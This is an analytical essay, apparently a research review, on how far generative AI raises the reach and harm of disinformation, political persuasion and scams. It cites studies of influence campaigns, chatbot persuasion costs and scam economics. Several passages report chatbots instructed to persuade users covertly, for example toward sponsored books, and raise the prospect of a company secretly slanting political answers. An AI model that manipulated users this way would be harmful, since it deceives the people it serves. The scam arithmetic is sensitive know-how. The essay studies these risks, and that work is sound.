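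The calculation can overstate how much posting more increases reach, for two reasons. It assumes that nobody else competes for the same views, which is roughly true for one small campaign but false if everyone adopts AI. It also assumes that each post's success is independent of the others', but a thousand variations on one dull cartoon, posted by accounts that nobody follows, will tend to fail together, just as many copies of one cyberattack do. The exponent of 1.5 is also only an example. With an exponent of 3, which makes large successes much rarer, ten times as many posts would give the top post only 2.2 times as many views.

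A more practical use of cheap content is to find out what works. The Chinese operators who campaigned against data centres had ChatGPT polish a report on how to use Facebook. In it, they planned to test topics, formats and audiences repeatedly and to combine ordinary posts with paid adverts. Operators who work this way need many attempts only until one does well, and can then pay to show it to more people.

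### The price of reach

Paid reach is cheap for a government. In the NATO centre's test, a thousand advert views cost about €0.63, so a million would cost around €630 if the price held. It might well not hold, because the test was small and its posts were deliberately non-political, whereas platforms often apply stricter rules to political adverts.

The same test lets us compare the cost of producing content with the cost of showing it to people. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues calculate that €10 pays for thousands of AI-generated images. The same amount would have bought about 16,000 advert views. Someone who spent €10 on making 2,000 images and another €10 on adverts could give each image eight views. A sensible campaign would make a few images and spend nearly all its money on adverts. Even a campaign that spent €10 on images and €130 on adverts would spend only 7% of its budget on production,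 so if images became free it could buy about 8% more adverts.

These figures support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about where the limit lies. They also show why the limit may not hold, because anyone with money can pay to loosen it.

Limited human attention does not restrict the supply of fake engagement, because the accounts that provide it are not people. Buyers presumably hope that ranking software or real users will mistake it for popularity. Platforms have become better at removing it. Five weeks after the purchase, they had removed an average of 50% of the fake accounts, with X removing 82% and TikTok only 4%. The average in the 2024 test was 13%. But sellers deliver about three-quarters of an order within 72 hours, so a false story about an election may already have had its intended effect by the time a platform removes the accounts.

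### Personas in other people's conversations

AI may also help with distribution. If so, the second premise of the bottleneck argument fails, because cheaper production would also make distribution easier. Older bots mostly post on their own pages and interact with one another, so real people rarely see them. In an analysis for the NATO centre, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, describes newer bots that comment under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians, which already have an audience. A language model can find suitable posts and write a short reply to fit each one, in the right language.

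After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles that took part in the online discussion and classed 22% of them, about 800, as fake. Many presented themselves as Poles or media professionals, and together they shifted blame away from Russia and played down the incident. The 22% doesn't measure how many people saw what these profiles posted. A popular post may have hundreds of comments, of which most readers see only the first few. Fake profiles also get harder to identify as imitation improves, so the figure could be too high or too low.

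A language model may also help a campaign protect the distribution it already has. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study in Taiwan and India, reports that Indian operators kept paying people to post because their labour was cheap, and used AI to vary the wording so that neither moderators nor software would notice the coordination. If this keeps posts up for longer, the same number of workers could reach more people, but the study does not measure whether this happened.

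Operators can also reach the existing readers of a publication. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", that used invented journalists to plant articles. An editor who accepts such an article gives it the outlet's audience for free. Fluent, plausible text matters a good deal here because the operator has to convince an editor before anyone else can read the article.

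### Stories that people repeated

The clearest evidence of large reach comes from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and passes them through a series of outlets to obscure their origin. Between July 2023 and December 2024, it released 11 stories claiming that Zelenskyy or his wife had bought luxuries such as a yacht, a Bugatti or a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Researchers could track each story by its vocabulary because, for example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before.

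Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, measured what share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained the words of each story. The share was below 0.1% before a story appeared. It averaged 7.5% in the week after the story appeared and 1% the week after that. X carried about 75,000 posts a day about Zelenskyy, so 7.5% comes to roughly 39,000 posts in a week. The stories' share of Google searches about him also rose from zero to more than 5%.

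Some of those posts debated or debunked the story, so the researchers had a language model classify a sample of 40,000 posts and excluded fact-checks. The share of posts accusing Zelenskyy of corruption rose from 10% to about 17% in the week of a release, so the new stories did not simply replace older accusations. This measure is rougher, since the model agreed with human coders on 73% of the posts they checked.

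Storm-1516 achieved this through distribution rather than volume. Investigators have attributed at least 65 stories to it over those 18 months, fewer than four a month, which is about as many as DCWeekly published every hour. Viginum, a French government unit, examined 77 of its stories and found that paid influencers with large followings did most of the early spreading, without widespread use of bots.

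AI does play a part in the campaign. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) reports that Storm-1516 spreads its material largely through the CopyCop websites, and presents leaked prompts and repetitive wording as evidence that a language model wrote the texts. These websites' own posts got little engagement in Graphika's review, but the two findings are compatible if the sites exist mainly to give an influencer something to link to. Soviet intelligence laundered stories in much the same way during the Cold War, and Warren and colleagues measured the effect of releasing a story regardless of whether AI wrote it, so how much AI added to the reach of these 11 stories is unknown.

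The case also gives a reason to doubt that limited attention is a protection, because when 7.5% of a conversation is about an imaginary yacht, less of it is about anything else. Warren and colleagues argue that displacing other topics can be a campaign's purpose. Earlier studies found no effect of foreign campaigns on votes or attitudes, and DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. But politicians take cues from what their supporters seem to be talking about, so a campaign might affect policy without changing anyone's beliefs. Warren and colleagues did not show that this happened with the 11 stories.

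When a prominent person repeats a story, the campaign reaches that person's audience without paying for it. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the campaign's stories. Ordinary users also spread the stories, to smaller audiences. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that the paid influencers take each story to communities "that want to believe" it, whose members then pass it on without knowing where it came from.

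## Audience self-selection: who consumes false content

People choose much of what they read, watch and answer, so the audience for false content, such as the communities that pass on Storm-1516's stories, differs from the general public. If the people who want such content already have as much as they can read, producing more of it should change little.

### The unmet-demand argument

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that a larger supply spreads more misinformation only if misinformation was scarce before, or if people wanted more of it than they could find. They think neither was true. Making up a story was easy long before AI, and plenty of false posts already go unnoticed. Misinformation is also rarely behind a paywall, unlike much good journalism. They think demand was already met because one false story does about as well as another if both support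 the same broad narrative. A reader who is sure that vaccines are a plot already has hundreds of articles and gains little from a thousand more.

They add that heavy consumers of misinformation differ from other people in traits such as low trust in institutions and strong partisanship, not in their access to it. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt ones.

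*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites the case of Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but overall consumption of fringe content did not measurably change, because users moved to similar sites. We would expect this if demand sets the amount people consume, although losing one of many suppliers is a fairly weak test.

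AI might also make false content more appealing. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that it can do the same for reliable news, which people consume far more of. They estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of false content by 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation. They take this range from *Research note* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022), which simulates an information score that rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation.

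A simplified calculation gives about the same range. Let *f* be the false share of the news people consume. If consumption of each kind rises in step with its appeal, the extra false content matches the extra reliable content only when false content's gain is larger by a factor of

(1 − *f*)/*f*.

This factor is 19 if 5% of the news is false and 99 if 1% is.

The estimate concerns the balance between true and false content, but harm may depend more on the amount of false content people read. Suppose people read 100 articles a month, five of them false, and choose articles in proportion to their appeal. If reliable articles become 10% more appealing and false ones become twice as appealing, the gain for false articles is ten times the gain for reliable ones, well short of the threshold. But almost nine of the 100 articles people read each month would then be false, up from five.

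### After the 2024 elections

Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, after elections in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They conclude that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more. AI's effect on an election can't be measured very precisely, because nobody can rerun the election without AI.

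They say the worry about quantity rests on three premises: AI helps producers of misinformation more than reliable publishers, the extra content reaches people, and it persuades them. They accept the first for the sake of argument and call the second the main bottleneck. On quality, they concede that cheaper production probably helps misinformation producers proportionally more, because newspapers have reputations to lose and already have more money to spend. But like Kapoor and Narayanan, they doubt that better fakes would add much.

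Simon and Altay argue that most people get their political news from a few sources they trust, so a flood of AI content from unknown sources would mostly not reach them. They are responding to the worry that such a flood would leave voters unsure what to believe, even if no single item persuades them. Their argument depends on the trusted sources staying careful, which they say mainstream outlets in Western democracies have done so far.

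Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, likewise expect AI to reinforce existing patterns of exposure more than it transforms them, and they expect most people to keep consuming little political news. They make an exception for groups with few resources, because AI relaxes limits on what these groups can produce and monitor. A small party or a poor government, unlike a well-staffed propaganda office, may have been short of articles before AI.

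### Exposure before generative AI

The case for self-selection rests largely on studies of what Americans saw around the 2016 election, years before ChatGPT.

Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, combined a television panel of about 100,000 people with panels that recorded computer and phone use, from January 2016 to December 2018. American adults spent about 460 minutes a day on media, at most 14.2% of it on news. Fake news took up 0.15% of their media time, or roughly 40 seconds a day, even though the researchers used a broad list of 98 sites that included very partisan ones such as Breitbart. Counting by site misses false claims in mainstream news and in posts that don't link to anything. The researchers note that they can't determine how much influence fake news has by measuring how common it is.

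Exposure to fake news varies widely between people. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched voter records to 16,442 Twitter accounts and estimated each person's feed from the posts of the accounts they followed. Fake news sources supplied 5% of all the political links in these feeds. About 164 accounts, 1% of the panel, received 80% of the fake news links. For the other 99%, fake news averaged 1.18% of the political links in a feed. Sharing was even more concentrated, with about 16 accounts, 0.1% of the panel, responsible for nearly 80% of it.

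These are potential exposures, since people don't read everything in their feeds. The typical account in the top 1% received almost 4,700 political links a day, compared with 49 for the typical member of the panel. Nobody can read that many, so reading was probably less concentrated than the 80% figure suggests.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is based on repeated surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and on the posts in their feeds. About 15 people, 1% of the sample, accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and 10% of the sample accounted for 98%. Exposure to ordinary news media was much less concentrated, with 1% of respondents accounting for 24% of it. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts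 a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Other platforms and subjects show a similar pattern. Budak and colleagues report that 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020, and that less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. They also note that the Internet Research Agency's posts reached 126 million people on Facebook but made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

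Much of this audience already agreed with what it saw. In Eady and colleagues' sample, self-described strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. The campaign favoured Donald Trump, so it mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for him. Grinberg and colleagues found that 16.3% of people on the right got at least 5% of their political links from fake news sources, compared with 2.5% of people on the left. But even people on the extreme right got, on average, 72% of their political links from a group of mainstream outlets.

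### Few viewers, or viewers who do not change

Self-selection might protect the public because few people see false content, or because those who see it already agree with it and so don't change their views. The exposure studies provide good evidence that few people see it, at least for the United States in those years. But a small share can still be a large number of people. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million American Twitter users may have seen at least one Russian post.

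The second conclusion needs evidence of what happened to people after they saw the content. Eady and colleagues asked the same people about their views in April 2016 and again just before the election, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts and changes in attitudes or votes. But this result depends mainly on people who saw many of the posts, most of whom were strong Republicans, and the researchers caution that a different audience could have produced a different result. If AI helps operators get replies under posts by journalists and politicians, their audience will include people who did not already agree, and the 2016 result is weak evidence of how those people would react.

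It is also hard to tell how the heaviest consumers came to hold their views. Someone may follow fake news sites because he is on the far right, or he may have moved to the far right partly because he followed them. A survey that starts in April can't show whether his views changed the year before.

### Small audiences that act

People who already agree with a message can still act on it. In Allen and colleagues' desktop data, 0.7% of people consumed more fake news than mainstream news and spent at least a minute a day on it. If that share held for all 245 million American adults at the time, it would be about 1.7 million people. Too few of them may be undecided to swing a national election, but a few dozen could harass a local official, and a single person could attack her.

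Budak and colleagues think the risk of harm is greatest among heavy consumers of false content. They cite research linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest, and they want platforms to measure exposure at the extremes as well as on average. They also warn against blaming a platform for everything people organize on it. For example, France's yellow-vest protesters coordinated on Facebook, but France had street protests long before Facebook, and it is unclear whether the yellow-vest protests would have been smaller without it.

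Such committed people probably already have more than enough broad narratives to make them angry, as a defender of the unmet-demand argument could reply. That reply is less convincing for specific accusations. A man who has read a hundred articles about election fraud may have nobody in particular to blame until he reads one that names an official in his own county. Cheap text makes it possible to write that article for every county, and none of the exposure studies tested the effect of doing so.

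### When supply creates demand

The claim that people can already find all the misinformation they want is weakest just after something happens. In the first hour after an explosion, people want to know who caused it, and reporters often can't tell them yet. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect in such "data voids", where little information is available, but they see no reason why it would do better than authentic content or falsehoods made without AI. However, there may be no authentic content to compete with at that point. Their argument is stronger for human-made falsehoods, because anyone can type a rumour in seconds. But making a convincing photograph of an invented suspect took longer before AI.

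New stories can also create new interest, as Storm-1516's did when people began to search for Zelenskyy's supposed luxuries. Although Simon, Altay and Mercier could call these stories more examples of an old narrative about Ukrainian corruption, the stories added to the older accusations instead of just replacing them, so the existing ones had apparently not met all the demand for that narrative.

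Demand may also grow over time. Open Forum's *How AI rots our information* describes an economic model by Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet in which disinformation helps keep people polarized. Polarized people look for content that confirms their views, and the money they bring in pays for more disinformation. If that is right, an audience that is fully supplied today could want more in a few years, partly because of what it has already read. The model shows how this could happen but doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

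People may also like AI-generated fakes more than other kinds. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) compares AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned misinformation, and counts a post as viral if its likes, replies and reposts put it in the top 1% for its month. The share of AI-generated images was 1.56 times as high among viral posts as among all posts, and the share of AI-generated videos was 1.25 times as high. Miscaptioned images and videos made up a slightly smaller share of viral posts than of all posts. This is some evidence against Simon and Altay's view that there is no good reason to expect more demand for AI-generated misinformation than for older kinds.

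A popular AI image may just replace an old photograph with a false caption, so its popularity is not evidence that people now see more misinformation in total. Engagement data also exaggerate the appeal of false content. In one study that Budak and colleagues cite, fake news sites received 7% of the clicks on links publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

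### Outside rich democracies

Simon, Altay and Mercier say that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they can't rule out larger harm elsewhere, though AI might also do more good there. The difference could be large because their argument relies on most people having access to reliable news and preferring it. If 30% of the news in a country were false, the simplified calculation would give a factor of only 2.3, compared with 19 at 5%.

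Platforms also do less to remove false content in these countries. According to Budak and colleagues, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13% of that time on content from outside the United States. In 2021 it offered its services in 110 languages but had reviewers for only 70. Budak and colleagues therefore expect people outside the United States and Western Europe to see more false and extreme content, although few studies have measured it. *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that platforms are closing down data sharing with researchers, particularly in the Global South, so better measurements may not come soon.

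### Content that nobody looked for

Self-selection protects people only if they control what they see. Most of the Russian posts in Eady and colleagues' data reached users who did not follow the Russian accounts, because friends or commentators they had chosen to follow reposted them.

Recommendation software could weaken people's control further by showing them posts from strangers. The evidence from before generative AI is fairly reassuring. Budak and colleagues report that in one study, only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. The ranked feed showed less content from untrustworthy sources, and switching it off had no measurable effect on political attitudes. David Rothschild, one of Budak's co-authors, told Undark in *Are We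 Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites.

But viewers can come across false claims without reaching extreme content. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) describes synthetic content across most social media sites, much of it designed to catch attention, rank high in search results or exploit the way platforms recommend posts. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) reports that "AI influencers", accounts made up largely or entirely of AI-generated material, give authoritative-sounding health advice to millions of users. Someone who watches fitness videos may see a false claim about a medicine even if they have none of the distrust or partisanship that leads people to look for misinformation.

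Chatbots and AI summaries go further because they answer the user's question directly, so the user may never choose a source. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news, but that share has very probably grown since. Many of these answers will be more accurate than what the user would have found alone. The danger is greater where a government controls how companies develop AI, since Nyhan and colleagues warn that such control could build the government's preferred narratives into the models. A student who asks such a model about a banned protest could get the official version without looking for propaganda.

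## Persuasion once someone is listening

A message changes someone's mind only if it reaches them and they believe it. The political scientist John Zaller called these steps receiving and accepting. Limited attention and self-selection mostly limit what people receive. AI could still increase harm without reaching more people if it made them far more likely to accept what they receive.

The two steps multiply:

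people persuaded = people who receive the message × share of them it persuades.

If 1% of a million people talk to a chatbot and it persuades 5% of them, 500 people change their minds.

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance. Researchers recruit people through survey websites, pay them to take part, and then show them a message or start a conversation. This is a good way to test whether AI can persuade. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that it leaves out the cost of getting voters' attention, which campaigns spend heavily on.

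### Results from paid listeners

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Reading a 200-word message by the same model moved people 6.1 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. These points measure shifts in average agreement, not the percentage of people who switched sides.

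The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, true or not. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Giving models personal details about the listener added less than half a point. That weakens the case that tailoring makes AI propaganda much more dangerous, although tailoring might still help get a reply. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat a single generic message in the United States. The British result on conversation deserves more weight because the sample was much larger.

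Conversations with AI have also shifted voters' preferences in election experiments. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a recent American, Canadian or Polish election. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes, the model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Lin and colleagues found larger effects than video adverts typically have, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real campaigns, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

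Until recently, AI seemed to persuade about as well as people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference. Newer models have done better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners, using a chat about a neutral topic as the control. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved listeners 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers moved them 6.9 points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more. When listeners could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

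AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The advantage therefore depends on people reading long replies, which they may be unwilling to do when they aren't being paid to take a survey.

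Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026 the same researchers questioned 2,782 of the listeners again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

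### From opinions to actions

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation with AI about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

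Instructing the model to supply information about the issue was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to sign the petition. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who did.

This makes self-selection less reassuring, because a message can get people who already agreed with it to act. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so the result is weak evidence about harassment or violence.

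### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to put a price on both steps. In their two survey experiments, with 10,417 participants in all, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video. In the first, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then estimated

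cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure / lasting effect of one exposure.

For video, Chen and colleagues used YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip. Political practitioners estimate that these cost about $50 per thousand views, or five cents each. Viewers at home pay less attention than study participants told to concentrate, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 specialists how much of the survey effect would remain at home. The median answer was 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, because field experiments often find tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. One percent of the 5-point survey effect is 0.05 points, and five cents divided by 0.0005 is $100.

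To find people to talk to the chatbot, the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta adverts, and 55 people wrote at least one message. That comes to $3.63 per conversation, plus about five cents to run the model. Assuming the full 5-point effect, each persuaded voter cost $74. Offering people $1 to take part brought this down to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a survey website, brought it to $48. These figures are for changing someone's opinion on one policy, which is easier than changing their vote.

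Recruitment accounts for almost 99% of the $74. By the cost-share formula, a campaign with a model that cost nothing to run could persuade only about 1% more people for the same money.

The ranking of chatbots and adverts is much less certain. Chen and colleagues discount the advert's effect by 99% but don't discount the chatbot's. Someone who chooses to type to a chatbot is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start, but the researchers acknowledge that their survey participants were more willing to engage than the people they recruited through Meta. Applying the same discount to both would make adverts about 74 times cheaper than chatbots. The table changes one assumption at a time.

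| Change to the assumptions | Advert | Chatbot, unpaid recruits |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $74 |
| Advert keeps 14% of its survey effect | $7 | $74 |
| Advert costs $8.10 per thousand views, the top of Google's range | $16 | $74 |
| Chatbot keeps half of its survey effect | $100 | $147 |
| Chatbot becomes twice as persuasive | $100 | $37 |
| Model costs nothing to run | $100 | $73 |

If adverts keep just over 2% of their survey effect, they are cheaper than all three ways of recruiting people to a chatbot.

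Chen and colleagues also conclude that adverts are easier to scale up. A month of adverts on YouTube could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000, whereas Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 persuaded voters. The estimate for Meta is less certain. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000, or 44 per 100,000 viewers, compared with 50 for YouTube. The Meta estimate assumes that the response rate would hold in a campaign more than 15,000 times larger, and it may also be too high because people respond more readily to a university than to other advertisers.

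Better models would make each conversation more effective. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two further experiments with 19,145 participants. On immigration, four models from 2025 raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points and the video by 5.9, although the video's figure came from an earlier study because a technical fault had left the screen blank in this one. The models were therefore about 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as the videos. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the $74 to between $32 and $49. The researchers measured opinions only straight after the conversation, so whether it lasts is unknown.

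Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A doubling that would be large for persuasiveness is therefore small for reach. Suppose a typical post reaches 1,000 people and persuades one of them. A post three times as persuasive would persuade three people, but a typical post shown to a hundred times as many people would persuade a hundred.

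Tappin's argument is convincing for someone who has to compete for an audience. But it depends on the extra viewers being as open to persuasion as the first ones, and they may not be if most of them already agree. It also matters less for someone whose audience is already large, since the main way left to increase the effect is to persuade more of the people in it.

### When the audience is already there

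More than a billion people already use chatbots by choice. *It’s the Algorithm, Stupid*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes the users of tools like ChatGPT as a "captive audience". Whoever controls a popular chatbot doesn't need to buy adverts to start a conversation. On Chen and colleagues' figures, the only remaining cost would be the five cents it takes to run the model, so if the effect stayed at 5 points, persuading a voter would cost $1 instead of $74. This way around the attention bottleneck is the most serious objection to the idea that limited exposure will keep AI persuasion in check.

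Shopping provides the best evidence of what a biased chatbot can do to people who came to it for something else. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used a search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

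| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Listing the sponsored books first made little difference compared with random choice, which would have led people to pick one 20% of the time. What the chatbot wrote about the books mattered much more. Warnings and labels did not reduce the effect by a statistically significant amount.

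Only 22% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, compared with 15% of those who used the one that hid its purpose. The figures Salvi and colleagues report imply that about 12% of people who used the search page suspected bias too, so the covert chatbot aroused hardly more suspicion than an ordinary search. But hiding the persuasion made it much less effective, so a company that wanted to avoid discovery would have to give up some influence.

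People's choice of book is easy to influence. Participants had come to find something to read, many titles would have suited them, and a poor choice mattered very little. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 in place of the book, roughly two-thirds took the money, whether or not a chatbot had tried to persuade them. Most voters care more about which party governs than about which free book they get, and they hear about the parties from many other sources. The experiment is therefore more relevant to questions where people have no firm view, such as a local ballot measure or an unfamiliar candidate.

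Even a small political effect could matter with an audience this large. Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot about an election, and a slant in its answers persuades one in 200 of them, a tenth of the effect that Chen and colleagues assumed. The slant would then persuade 50,000 people, almost as many as they estimated would be persuaded by adverts shown to half of all American adults.

Cheap content has little to do with this danger. An outside propagandist who can produce a million articles for nothing still doesn't control a popular chatbot's answers, although he may try to plant material that it will repeat. The company that owns the chatbot gains the most, along with any government that can give the company orders. As Hackenburg and colleagues note in their work on expert persuaders, such companies could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue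 for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. Outsiders can compare a chatbot's answers to the same question, but they would struggle to prove that a slant is deliberate without seeing the company's instructions to the model.

Campaigns are also looking for cheaper ways to start conversations. American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to answer the replies. If starting a conversation by text cost 50 cents, Chen and colleagues' method would give a cost of $11 per persuaded voter, assuming the effect was as large as in the survey. On social media, users bring chatbots into political arguments themselves.

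### People who are free to leave

No experiment has yet shown lasting, large-scale changes of opinion among people who joined a conversation unpaid and could leave at any time. Chen and colleagues came closest when they recruited unpaid participants through Meta adverts. These people could ignore the advert or close the chat, and 55 of them wrote something. But the researchers did not measure whether they changed their minds, and took the 5-point effect from the paid survey.

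In the 2025 experiments on 707 issues, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. This suggests that some people don't mind arguing with a chatbot. But they had already set aside time for a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call voluntary engagement a "critical bottleneck". When Chen and colleagues offered people $1, more than a quarter of those who wrote one message did not write a second.

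How much the fading matters depends on the aim. A campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election needs the effect to last only a few days, while someone who wants to turn people against vaccines needs it to last for years. If the effect Chen and colleagues measured faded as much over ten months as AI's effect did in the contest with expert persuaders, the $74 would rise to about $200.

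Repeated conversations might make up for the fading of persuasive effects. Many people talk to the same chatbot every day and may come to trust it, as victims come to trust scammers who write to them for weeks. All the effects described here were measured after one or a few conversations, so they don't show whether small effects add up over a year or level off after the first week. A chatbot company could find out by slanting its answers to a random group of users and surveying all users months later, but it would have to manipulate its customers' political views.

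## Scams: cheap conversation and the search for victims

A fraudster can email a million people for almost nothing, but then he has to talk to the ones who reply. Most of them drop out before sending any money, sometimes after weeks of messages. These failed conversations take up much of a fraudster's time, and AI can make them much cheaper.

### Why some scam emails are implausible

In a well-known kind of scam email, a stranger claims to have a fortune trapped in West Africa and offers a share to anyone who helps move it. Of the emails in one online catalogue of scams, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Mentioning Nigeria seems a strange choice, since many people associate the country with this fraud.

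*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argues that the absurd story in these emails helps the scammer. People who see through it don't reply, so those who do are unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would get more replies and more victims but make less profit, because the scammer would spend most of his time on people who eventually back out.

Let *d* be the share of people who would pay if the scammer pursued them, *G* his net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if *dG* is greater than (1 − *d*)*C*, which means

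*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*).

If 1% of people would pay, a success has to earn at least 99 times what a failure costs.

Suppose a scammer can send a million people either an implausible email or a plausible one. Each reply leads to a conversation that costs him $50 in labour, and each victim pays him $2,000. He breaks even if 2.5% of the people who reply end up paying. If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to $1, he breaks even at 0.05%.

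| Email | Replies | Victims | Profit at $50 a conversation | Profit at $1 a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 100 | 10 | $15,000 | $19,900 |
| Plausible | 2,000 | 20 | −$60,000 | $38,000 |

When a conversation costs $50, only the implausible email makes money. At $1, the plausible email earns the scammer more and doubles the number of victims. He switches to it when the cost falls below about $10.50. Until then, cheaper conversation raises his profit but not the number of victims. Real scammers can choose among many wordings, so the change would probably be more gradual.

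Self-selection limits the audience for political misinformation, but in Herley's model it helps the scammer, because the people most likely to pay select themselves. Once conversation takes little effort, he no longer needs them to do so and can talk to people who would have dismissed the old email.

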